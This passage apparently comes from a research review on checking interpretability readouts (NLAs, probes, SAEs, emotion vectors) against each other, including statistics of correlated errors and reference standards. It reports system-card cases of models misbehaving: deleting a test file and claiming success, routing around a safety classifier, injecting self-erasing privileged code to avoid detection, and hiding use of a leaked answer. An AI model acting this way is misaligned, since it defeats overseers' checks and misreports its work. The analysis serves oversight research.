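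Correlated errors make a joint flag less reliable almost entirely through shared false alarms. If the errors correlate at 0.5 only among the transcripts that aren't real cases, a joint flag is right 38% of the time. If they correlate at 0.5 only among the real cases, it is right 79% of the time, slightly more often than if the errors were independent. So the most useful question about two tools is what could make both flag an ordinary transcript.

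A joint negative is less reliable when the tools tend to miss the same cases. If neither tool flags a transcript, the chance that it is a real case falls from 5% to about 0.3% if their errors are independent, and to 0.7% if ρ = 0.5. These low figures assume that each tool detects 80% of real cases. In Liu and Liu's experiment with financial filings, both readouts found nothing at the last token before the decision, although the disclosure was influencing the model's recommendation.

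### When both tools recover the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text the model has read. A tool that recovers this text can answer many questions correctly without detecting anything the model did with it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and attributes many apparent successes of activation oracles to it. An oracle is trained mostly to predict tokens near a given activation, so it can answer by paraphrasing the nearby text. The oracle is also a capable language model and can sometimes work out the answer itself.

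Two such tools could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a transcript contains a staged scenario in which an AI model discovers an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. An outside team's oracle and the developer's NLA might both recover enough of the story to identify it as a typical safety test. Both would then report a test, whether or not the examined model had detected one.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined how much verbalizers reveal beyond the input text. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One verbalizer they tested was a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. They tested it on factual questions about something in a short text,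 such as a country's currency. On Llama-3.1-8B, the verbalizer answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. The ordinary model also scored 64% when given the text and no activations.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. Llama again averaged about 64%. Good performance on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the text, which was already accepted.

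Li and colleagues' next experiment separated the verbalizer's knowledge from the examined model's. They taught the examined model facts about invented people with made-up foods, sports and countries. A verbalizer that had never seen those facts got none of them right. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had learned the facts. An accurate reading of the examined model should have scored zero, but the verbalizer gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer could only have learned the invented names from its own training.

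These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and verbalizers older than the NLA. For NLAs, the evidence is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, although a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer texts they trained on. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to show that NLA descriptions become more informative. Denamganaï cites a finding by Anurin that the released NLAs largely summarize their input. Another model's reconstructor could use the descriptions, although performance fell by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that were mainly about how one model processes a text should work much less well with another model's reconstructor. Denamganaï concludes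 that matching descriptions to the right conversations, as in his own test, shows only that the descriptions reflect the input.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest evidence to the contrary. The models it tested each conceal one secret word: moon, ship or snow. Models with the same base received the same text, which contained none of the words. The NLA for the base model named the right word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this, because the same text led to three different answers.

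Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the same input to a fine-tuned model and its original, then subtracted one activation from the other, which should remove most of what the text itself contributes. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the verbalizer has nothing from the user to paraphrase. The two studies support each other less than independent studies would, since they share five authors and both use Anthropic's released NLAs on the same kind of model. But together with the test on writers' native languages in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they make it hard to argue that NLAs only repeat their input.

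An NLA can detect information that isn't in the text, but a particular description may not contain any. A language model that sees only the transcript, not the activations, is a useful baseline. If it flags the same transcripts as the probe and the NLA, the agreement between those two tools adds little. Their agreement would be more interesting if both indicated that the model being studied had treated an obviously artificial transcript as real, because a tool that only recovered the text would indicate a test.

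Vague readings make agreement even easier. An answer like "the model is considering how to respond appropriately" is consistent with almost any probe score. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and asking for specifics produces confident but made-up details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data and gave the oracle activations from more layers, but found that its capability improved only marginally. Both sides therefore need to decide beforehand which readings would count as disagreement.

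### Shared judges, prompts and formulas

Two teams may also share a definition of awareness because they use the same language model as a judge, one to label reasoning traces as aware or unaware for training a probe, and the other to grade an NLA's descriptions. Donnelly and colleagues show how much the results can depend on the judge's instructions. They had a judge check the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, for suspicion that someone is evaluating the model and for remarks that the prompt looks like a test question. On the benchmark MMLU, the judge found such suspicion in none of the responses and remarks about test questions in 34.5%.

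Students asking for homework help also send the model test questions, so a remark that a prompt contains test questions doesn't show evaluation awareness. If a judge counted such remarks as evaluation awareness, its labels would train the probe to flag homework, and it would also accept NLA descriptions that mention an exam. The two tools would then agree because of the judge's repeated error. Separate judges with separately written instructions would help, although two language models may apply similar criteria for what counts as a test.

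Teams can also share contrast prompts, the matched descriptions of a test and of ordinary use from which researchers calculate a direction. Donnelly and colleagues compare ten probes, including one based on Anthropic's prompts. That is sensible for a benchmark of existing methods, but an outside tool built from the developer's prompts would share any flaw in them.

The two tools can be close variants. The R-lens modifies the J-lens by replacing the ordinary derivatives with rules for tracing how much each part of the network contributes to the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that both lenses read the same activations and use the same final steps to express the result in the same vocabulary. The R-lens can bring out different directions, especially in early layers, but neither lens can express a concept missing from their shared vocabulary. If a developer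 used the J-lens and an outside team used the R-lens, agreement would mostly show that the result doesn't depend on how each lens traces effects through the network. An outside tool can also use the developer's method as a component. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measure a model's uncertainty along directions they get by mapping words for doubt and certainty back through the J-lens matrix. An error in that matrix would affect both their tool and the J-lens.

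### How Anthropic checked its NLA readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check the NLA readings in their case studies. All the checks took place within Anthropic, so none had independent builders or operators. The checks differ in how much else they shared with the NLA.

In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and gone back to it instead of using the tool's result. The team then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and the model attended to this early answer more strongly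 than to the tool's result.

The agreement is good evidence about where the number came from, because the graph works on a different principle from the NLA and has no verbalizer, so it would be unlikely to reproduce a detail the NLA had invented. But the same team applied both methods to the same transcript and already knew from the NLA what to look for. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The graph confirms the number's route, but that route is compatible with both deception and a harmless preference for the model's own arithmetic.

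Early versions of Opus 4.6 gave some replies in foreign languages, such as one in Russian. This case received a stronger check because the team later found training data that paired English prompts with foreign-language answers. The NLA evidence was already fairly specific, since references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, which argues against the verbalizer mentioning languages at random.

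A second readout could have confirmed that the model was representing Russian, but a good readout would probably find this whatever the cause, because the model was about to write Russian. Suppose a Russian-language probe would give a positive result 95% of the time if faulty training data caused the behavior and 90% of the time if something else did. A positive result would multiply the odds in favor of faulty data by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If a search of the training data would find mismatched pairs 95% of the time when they were the cause and 10% of the time otherwise, finding them would multiply the odds by 9.5. These numbers are made up, but the training data counts for more because a search for mismatched pairs could easily have found none if the explanation was wrong.

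The data is also more independent of the NLA than another reading would be. The examples existed before the team ran the tool, and anyone with access can read them without choosing a layer, a threshold or a grader. The check isn't conclusive, because some mismatched pairs might turn up in any large training set. If the team retrained the model without those pairs and the behavior disappeared, that would be stronger evidence, but only about what caused the behavior. It wouldn't confirm that the model had formed a view about the user, as the NLA's output suggested, because training on mismatched pairs could instead have taught it to answer in Russian when English text reads like a translation.

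No comparable record exists for evaluation awareness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to rely on three indirect checks.

The team first compared transcripts from different sources. The NLA marked more than 5% of transcripts as aware on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The labels didn't come from the NLA, so this check is somewhat independent. The team also included real user traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and found low awareness there too. This resembles Campbell and Fiske's second requirement, because it suggests that the NLA doesn't simply respond to alarming content. But real traffic and evaluations also differ in layout and style.

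The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In that evaluation, the NLA marked fewer transcripts as aware than the number in which the model mentioned a test. The team attributes this to randomly sampling 50 tokens from long responses. However, the NLA's descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the model's explicit remarks. The NLA therefore did poorly in the one evaluation where the model's statements offered a substantial check.

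In the second check, the team steered the model toward and away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the NLA's measurements moved in the expected direction on all of them. The steering direction came from a pair of contrasting prompts, not from the NLA. But the team added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so some of the change in the activation comes directly from that addition, as it would for a probe at that layer. The result of steering toward awareness mainly shows that the NLA can read a direction that researchers have added, as in Viswanath's experiments. The result of steering away is more informative, because the NLA's original flags became rarer when the team subtracted the direction. This links those flags to something the contrasting prompts also capture, which may be the topic of testing.

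The third check made the user prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. Claude rewrote the prompts without an interpretability tool, and a separate Claude grader judged many of the new versions more realistic. The verbalizer had also learned how to write descriptions from Claude's summaries. If Claude associates tests with multiple-choice options and formal wording, it will remove those cues, and if the verbalizer has the same association, its descriptions will mention tests less often, even if the examined model's representation of the situation has not changed.

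Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark layout applies to all three checks, so they can't count as three independent confirmations that the model believed it was being tested. An outside team could add a check that shares less with them by having people write prompts in which layout and realism vary separately. Some prompts would keep the multiple-choice format but make clear that a real student needs the answer. Others would recast questions as casual messages that still contain signs of a staged scenario. If the results from both the outside probe and the NLA changed with the signs of a real or staged situation but not with the format, their agreement would be much harder to explain by layout.

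## What disagreement between the two shows

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a disagreement between two of the company's own tools. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. One tool was an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in English much as an NLA does. At about 10% of tokens, its descriptions referred to a grader, for example "grading will check this". The other tool was an SAE. Its feature for knowingly breaking rules became active during the deletion, but no feature for graders did.

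Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because it mentioned grading at so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. This may be right, but the verbalizer could have picked up the topic of grading from a sentence in the system prompt, which said that most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass. Running the SAE on transcripts where the model openly discusses a grader would show whether it has such a feature. Deleting the sentence about reward would show whether the verbalizer's references to grading depend on it.

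### What a split result can establish

A disagreement between the two tools is weak evidence about whether a transcript is a real case. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 transcripts are real cases, and each tool has a true-positive rate t of 0.8 and a false-positive rate f of 0.1. If their errors are independent, the tools disagree on about 187 transcripts, of which 16 are real cases. A transcript on which they disagree therefore has an 8.6% chance of being a real case, compared with 5% for a transcript picked at random.

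Dependent errors don't change this figure. If ρ is again the correlation between the tools' results given the true state, the probabilities that a particular tool flags a transcript and the other doesn't are

P(split | real case) = (1 − ρ) · t(1 − t)

P(split | not a real case) = (1 − ρ) · f(1 − f)

If ρ is the same in both groups and less than 1, the factor 1 − ρ cancels in Bayes' theorem, so shared errors make disagreements rarer without changing how much evidence each one provides.

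Researchers can learn more about the tools from disagreement than from agreement. If both tools answer the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so with 187 disagreements, at least one tool must be wrong on 94 or more transcripts. Researchers can work this out without a reference standard. If the tools agreed on every transcript, they could still be wrong about any number of them. But often the tools answer different questions, and then the calculation doesn't apply.

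### Seven explanations

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeating the measurement with new random seeds or samples removes the disagreement |
| Different thresholds | Both tools rank the cases in nearly the same order, and moving one threshold removes the disagreement |
| Different layers or positions | The disagreement disappears when both tools read the same activation |
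| One tool is outside the data its makers fitted it on | The tools agree on cases like that data, and refitting on more varied data removes the disagreement elsewhere |
| The tools measure different properties | When researchers change one property and hold the other fixed, only one tool's readings change |
| The claim is ill-defined | People who accept all the readings still reach different verdicts, depending on their definitions |
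| One tool is wrong | The disagreement survives the other checks, and one tool also fails on similar cases with a known answer |

When each run takes a lot of compute, it is easy to underestimate how much results vary by chance. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), steering a model toward calm raised its benchmark score by 6.4 percentage points with one random seed, but by only 2.1 points over ten seeds, with a confidence interval that included zero. Steering toward desperation raised it by 2.0 points over ten seeds. Two teams that each ran one seed could easily have disagreed about which emotion helps.

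Thresholds can differ even within one system card. To monitor training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which an SAE feature reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. For evaluation awareness, it presented examples from the top 5% of probe scores. A transcript at the 97th percentile on both tools would meet the probe's threshold but not the feature's.

The right token position for reading a direction can depend on the model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction for "this task is going badly" in three open-weight models. In two of them, they could average its score over the model's whole turn. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction passed their checks only at the tokens between turns, so a team that averaged over the whole turn could get a misleading result even though the direction works at those tokens.

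The Mythos Preview system card reports another disagreement, which may have arisen because a probe was used on data unlike the data it was fitted on. Anthropic compared a probe for evaluation awareness with the verbalizer's descriptions on simulated conversations designed to test the model's behavior. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the descriptions. The team had fitted it on pairs of prompts in which one openly described the situation as a test, but before the comparison they removed the conversations whose setup mentioned evaluation. The probe therefore had to detect unannounced tests after being fitted on announced ones. If this is the cause, the two tools should agree much better on the conversations the team removed. Anthropic's description of the probe gives neither its layer nor its token position, so a difference in position could also be responsible. The system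 card shows four conversations that both tools flagged and none on which they disagreed.

In another episode, both tools may have been right. A safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the flag later. SAE features for secrecy and policy violations activated, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features show the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. A test could vary the workaround and the model's view of it separately, for example by having the user explicitly authorize the same workaround. If Anthropic is right, the features should stay active.

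Better readings can't settle every disagreement. Anthropic uses "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior that resemble human emotions and come from internal representations of emotion concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which emotions must reorganize processing, for instance by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions. It concludes from Anthropic's results that Claude merely represents emotional concepts. The two sides could agree on every emotion score and still disagree about whether Claude has functional emotions.

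It is reasonable to conclude that one tool is wrong only if these explanations fail, and even then the fault may lie in one version of it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites a finding that implementation choices can reduce the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03. Changing one choice at a time can show which one matters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) does this by deriving emotion vectors for the same models from two sets of stories, each written by a different model.

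### Relaxed destruction and desperate cheating

The Mythos Preview system card applies emotion vectors, SAE features and activation verbalizers to several kinds of misbehavior. Peiris points out that it doesn't report all three for the episodes where comparing them would be most useful.

| Misbehavior | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions without permission | Reported | Reported | Reported |
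| Cheating after repeated failure | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Covering up a violation | Not reported | Reported | Reported |

Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete, by cutting off real coding transcripts just before the action and having the model continue them. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion scores were also higher before destructive actions than before the model paused to think.

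Negative emotions seemed to be the problem when the model repeatedly failed at a task. In one episode, a user asked it to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The desperation score rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped when it settled for a trivial version with the free variables set to zero. The score rose again when the model doubted that this would work. The scores for "hopeful" and "satisfied" climbed as it confidently presented its final proof, which was wrong. In some other episodes, high scores for desperation or frustration came before reward hacking.

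These results suggest conflicting remedies, since making the model calmer might reduce cheating but increase destructive actions. The results are still compatible, because people may cheat when desperate and be careless when relaxed. Anthropic suspects that negative emotion vectors make the model stop and think, as people do when they ruminate.

Peiris notices that persona vectors, directions for personality traits, had the same effect as the negative emotion vectors. Steering toward "perfectionist" also made the model deliberate more and destroy less, but perfectionism isn't an emotion. She thinks paranoia and perfectionism may both shift the model toward treating its situation as one that calls for care.

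This is part of a broader disagreement between two hypotheses. Under the functional-emotions hypothesis, internal states that work like emotions cause the misbehavior. Under the situational-context hypothesis, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has left or how likely it is to be watched, and behaves as agents in such situations usually do. Emotion vectors would then capture part of this representation, as in Peiris's earlier objection, and desperation scores would fall when the model finds a way to finish the task, even by cheating.

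Peiris considers the satisfaction score on the wrong proof an anomaly for the functional-emotions hypothesis, because the model had achieved nothing. This seems hasty, since people are often satisfied with wrong proofs and the model may have taken its proof to be correct. Her argument from the persona vectors is stronger.

### The cross-reference nobody has published

Peiris expects the hypotheses to make different predictions about the two cover-ups. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and made the code erase itself afterwards. The verbalizer's descriptions were full of excitement while the model planned the exploit, but became strategic during the cleanup, for example "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database and submitted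 it with a widened confidence interval to avoid suspicion. SAE features for strategic manipulation were active in both cases.

Peiris proposes running each tool on the episodes where Anthropic reported only the other.

| Missing measurement | Expected if emotions drive the behavior | Expected if situations drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors during the cover-ups | A recognizable emotional pattern that follows the SAE features and continues through the concealment | Scores that respond while the model builds the exploit but go flat during the concealment |
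| SAE features during repeated failure | Features for reward hacking become active after desperation rises | They become active before desperation rises, or at the same time |

She also suggests measuring the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature representing unsafe code, whose three closest emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is small, but much larger than the similarity of about 0.01 typical of two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions, like that of Llama-3.3-70B. The emotion vectors can also capture more of a feature together than any one of them does alone. Ten vectors at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of 0.13 to the feature, would together account for 17% of its squared length. It would therefore be better to measure how much of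 each concealment feature lies in the space spanned by all 171 emotion vectors.

If the emotion scores went flat during a cover-up, that would show that emotion vectors can miss serious misbehavior, which is Peiris's practical concern. It would be weaker evidence about causes, because emotions might drive reward hacking without being involved in concealment. The vectors did respond before destructive actions in coding transcripts, even though such transcripts look nothing like the stories used to derive them, so a failure of the vectors on coding transcripts is a less likely explanation. A clear emotional pattern would not refute the situational-context hypothesis either, since people who hide something are often described as afraid or guilty.

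SAE features also capture more than the situation. In another episode, a feature for guilt and shame became active when the model emptied files it had no tool to delete. A more direct way to distinguish the hypotheses would be to remove the emotional part of a situational direction, steer with what remains, and check whether the misbehavior still changes.

As of early December 2026, no research paper appears to include Peiris's cross-reference, though she notes that Anthropic may already have the results internally. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, cites her test as addressing an ambiguity in the emotion vectors. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is aware of transgressive actions while taking them, which is compatible with both hypotheses.

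The closest experiment is in *Breaking Bad*, from November 2026. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or any mention of hacking. They derived a direction from the difference between the two sets, then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly. The model cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the direction, at a quarter of the activation's length, reduced this to 39%, a larger effect than subtracting a desperation direction. The score along the direction also dropped sharply after the model cheated, much like the desperation score in Mythos Preview.

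These results favor the situational-context hypothesis, but the evidence is mixed. When the team split their direction into a part for mood and a part for the state of the task, the mood part alone reduced cheating the most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction also didn't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. None of this evidence comes from Claude or from cover-ups.

### When a description leaves something out

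In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood compared two of the released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, with linear probes on the same activations. Each model answered opinion questions twice, once in their original form and once with an influence added. The influence could be a persona who states a preference, or "social proof", a claim that most people in a survey chose a certain option. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the answer changed in the direction of the influence. With Qwen, this happened in 19% of persona trials and 23% of social proof trials. With Gemma, it happened in 7% and 9%.

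Sood took the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt and had the NLA describe it. Sood then trained a simple classifier to predict facts about the trial from the words in the description, and a linear probe to predict them from the activation itself, and tested both on questions not used in training. The classifier predicted the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the influence with an AUC of at least 0.81 where Sood could measure it. It did much worse at predicting whether the influence had changed the answer.

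| AUC for whether the answer changed | Persona | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the NLA's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Classifier using only the model's answer | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |
| Linear probe limited to one dimension | 0.490 | 0.765 |

The descriptions were no more useful than the answer alone. They did better on another dataset, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

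In trials where the probe indicated that the influence made a difference, the NLA's descriptions mostly left this out. The tools didn't contradict each other, because the descriptions didn't state that the influence made no difference. As in Chalnev's comparison, only the probe had learned from labeled examples, and Sood acknowledges that this favors the probe. The omission doesn't show that the NLA misread the activation.

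It is also unclear what the probe detected. A model is easier to sway when it is uncertain of its answer, so the probe may have detected that uncertainty instead of the influence's effect. Fitting the same probe to activations from the prompts without the influence would help distinguish the two. If the refitted probe predicted equally well which answers would change once the influence was added, it would be measuring how easily the model can be swayed.

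Sood suspects that the NLA's training never rewarded it for reporting the effect. Adding a true sentence about whether the influence had worked helped the reconstruction no more than adding a false one, and the reconstruction was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This fits Sood's explanation, but the reconstructor may have handled the true and false sentences badly because they don't resemble normal NLA descriptions.

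The two tools can also appear to disagree because the language model grading the descriptions misses information in them. Sood inserted the same unusual word into every description of a swayed trial and asked a judge to pick the swayed trial from each pair. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. This test may be too harsh, because a judge could notice the word without knowing what it marked. Still, when a judge doesn't find some information in a description, researchers should check that it can find that information when they insert it themselves.

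### How practitioners chose between explanations

Users of older explanation methods faced the same problem. These methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, such as how much a bankruptcy contributed to a loan rejection. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

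The team then showed 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or say that it depends. They chose a method called KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and another called Gradient times Input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said the methods LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

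Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using their favorite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is small, but it suggests that even people who work with these tools often lack a principled way to choose. Krishna and colleagues also cite later research by Han and others, which found that the methods all approximate the model with a simpler one near the input but define "near" and measure the error differently, so some of the disagreements were between correct answers to different questions.

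### The experimenters' regress

Choosing the explanation that matches intuition means judging a tool by whether it gives the expected result. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists face a version of this problem, which he called the experimenters' regress, whenever they look for something new. They need a good instrument to find the right result, but they need to know the right result to tell whether the instrument is good.

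His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported around 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminum bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either their detectors were missing real waves or Weber's was giving false detections. But nobody could find out whether waves that strong were reaching Earth without already knowing which detectors worked.

The same circular reasoning can arise in a dispute over evaluation awareness. Suppose the developer's NLA indicates that the model recognized a test, but an outside probe indicates that it didn't. The developer can say that the probe is insensitive, and the outside team can say that the NLA's output is confabulated. Each side is then using its own tool's result as evidence that the other tool is faulty.

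The usual reply is calibration, which means testing each instrument on a signal of known strength. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into the detector bars and found that their analysis detected these pulses better than his. Collins objected that this assumes the pulses affect a detector as gravitational waves would. Weber argued that his analysis was better suited to real waves. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin defended the critics, pointing out that they had also applied Weber's analysis to their own data and still found no waves. Calibration didn't settle the dispute alone, but it forced Weber to make a further claim that his critics could test.

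Calibration of readouts works best when the known cases don't depend on any reading of the model's internal states. Sood's cases meet this condition because anyone can check whether the answer changed by comparing the model's two responses. If two tools disagree about whether an influence changed an answer, testing both on these cases can show which one predicts such changes better.

For a belief such as "this is a test", researchers have to test a tool on a substitute, such as a prompt that announces a test or a model trained to have a known state. Collins's objection then applies, and Anthropic's probe for evaluation awareness illustrates the problem. A probe trained on announced tests could do well on more of them and still fail on tests the model has to recognize without being told. Success on known cases is therefore evidence that a tool works on disputed cases only to the extent that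 the two are similar.

Failure on known cases is harder to excuse. If a tool can't detect that a model recognizes an openly announced test, its defenders have to explain why an unspoken suspicion would be easier to detect. They might have an answer, as Weber thought he did, but it should lead to a prediction others can check.

Researchers can also check how far a calibration extends by making the known cases gradually more like the disputed ones. They could begin with prompts that announce a test, then replace the announcement with strong hints, and finally leave only small signs that the scenario is staged. If the NLA and the probe agree until the hints become subtle, the researchers know which change in the prompts makes the tools disagree and can study it directly. If the tools disagree even on announced tests, there is little point in arguing about what either shows on harder cases.

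## When the developer's tool is taken as the correct answer

Cases with a known answer are scarce on a closed model, but the developer's tool is already available. The easiest way to evaluate an outside team's probe is therefore to use the developer's NLA as the reference standard, counting how often the probe matches it and treating every mismatch as the probe's mistake.

There are good reasons to treat the developer's tool as correct. The developer has the weights and can afford the compute to train a verbalizer on them. It also has the training data, which Anthropic used to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. Its researchers have probably read far more of the model's transcripts than any outsider will, so they know some of the tool's tendencies, such as producing made-up book titles. For someone who had to choose between the two tools and knew nothing else about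 them, the developer's would be the sensible choice.

But the better of two tools can still be wrong often enough to make a poor standard. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration says that manufacturers who compare a new medical test with anything less than a reference standard should report the result as agreement, not accuracy. Researchers who use language models as measuring instruments are often less careful. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 50 such measurement tasks from leading social science journals. For 39 of them, the researchers had compared the model's output with measurements they treated as correct, and for 16 they had used measurements from other software. When that software was an off-the-shelf tool, they mostly hadn't checked that it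 worked for their task. Desai and colleagues consider agreement with such measurements little evidence that the model's output is valid.

### How a perfect tool can look bad

Suppose a state is present in 100 of 2,000 transcripts, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that the developer's tool has a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and that an outside tool labels every transcript correctly.

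| | Developer's tool flags | Developer's tool doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool flags | 70 | 30 |
| Outside tool doesn't flag | 95 | 1,805 |

Anyone who treats the developer's 165 flags as the real cases will conclude that the outside tool caught 70 of 165, or 42%. They will also count the 30 real cases that only the outside tool found as false alarms.

For the general formulas, let the outside tool have true-positive rate t₁ and false-positive rate f₁, and the developer's tool t₂ and f₂. With base rate b and independent errors,

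apparent true-positive rate = (b·t₁t₂ + (1 − b)·f₁f₂) ÷ (b·t₂ + (1 − b)·f₂)

apparent false-positive rate = (b·t₁(1 − t₂) + (1 − b)·f₁(1 − f₂)) ÷ (b(1 − t₂) + (1 − b)(1 − f₂))

For a perfect outside tool, t₁ is 1 and f₁ is 0, so the first formula reduces to the share of the developer's flags that are right, and the 42% reflects the developer's tool.

The perfect tool's apparent accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 2,000 transcripts were real cases, the developer's tool would flag 700 of them and 50 non-cases, and the perfect tool would appear to catch 700 of 750, or 93%. That looks much better, but the perfect tool would also flag 300 of the 1,250 transcripts the developer's tool didn't flag, for an apparent false-positive rate of 24%. Researchers often test readouts on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, then use them where real cases are rare, so the same two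 tools can appear to agree well in one study and poorly in another.

Dependent errors have the opposite effect. The next table compares the perfect tool with three others that are exactly as accurate as the developer's.

| Outside tool | Actual true-positive rate | Apparent rate at a 5% base rate | Apparent rate at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 42% | 93% |
| As accurate as the developer's, independent errors | 70% | 33% | 66% |
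| As accurate as the developer's, errors correlated at 0.5 | 70% | 66% | 83% |
| Copy of the developer's tool | 70% | 100% | 100% |

At the 5% base rate, a mediocre tool that shares many of the developer's mistakes scores higher than the perfect one, and a copy of the developer's tool scores highest. An outside team could therefore raise its score by building its tool from the developer's data and prompts.

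False alarms by the developer's tool cause most of the drop in the apparent true-positive rate. If the developer's tool caught every real case but kept its false-positive rate of 0.05, the perfect tool would still appear to catch only 51%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 without reducing the misses would raise that to 79%. With no false alarms, the apparent rate would be correct as long as the two tools' errors were independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the reference test never raises a false alarm but misses half of the infected patients. A new test that catches 80% of infected patients appears to catch 80% when the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% when the errors correlate at 0.4 among the infected.

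A single agreement figure can hide all of this. In the first table above, the tools agree on 1,875 of 2,000 transcripts, or 94%, but a tool that never flagged anything would agree with the developer's on 92%. The percentage also depends on which tool is taken as the standard. The outside tool flags 42% of the transcripts that the developer's tool flags, while the developer's tool flags 70% of those that the outside tool flags. The FDA therefore recommends publishing the full table of four counts and stating which test the percentages take as the standard.

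### Correcting for known errors

If the developer's error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the counts. Let N be the number of transcripts, n₁ the number the outside tool flags, n₂ the number the developer's tool flags, and u the number that only the outside tool flags. Then

corrected true-positive rate = (n₁(1 − f₂) − u) ÷ (n₂ − N·f₂)

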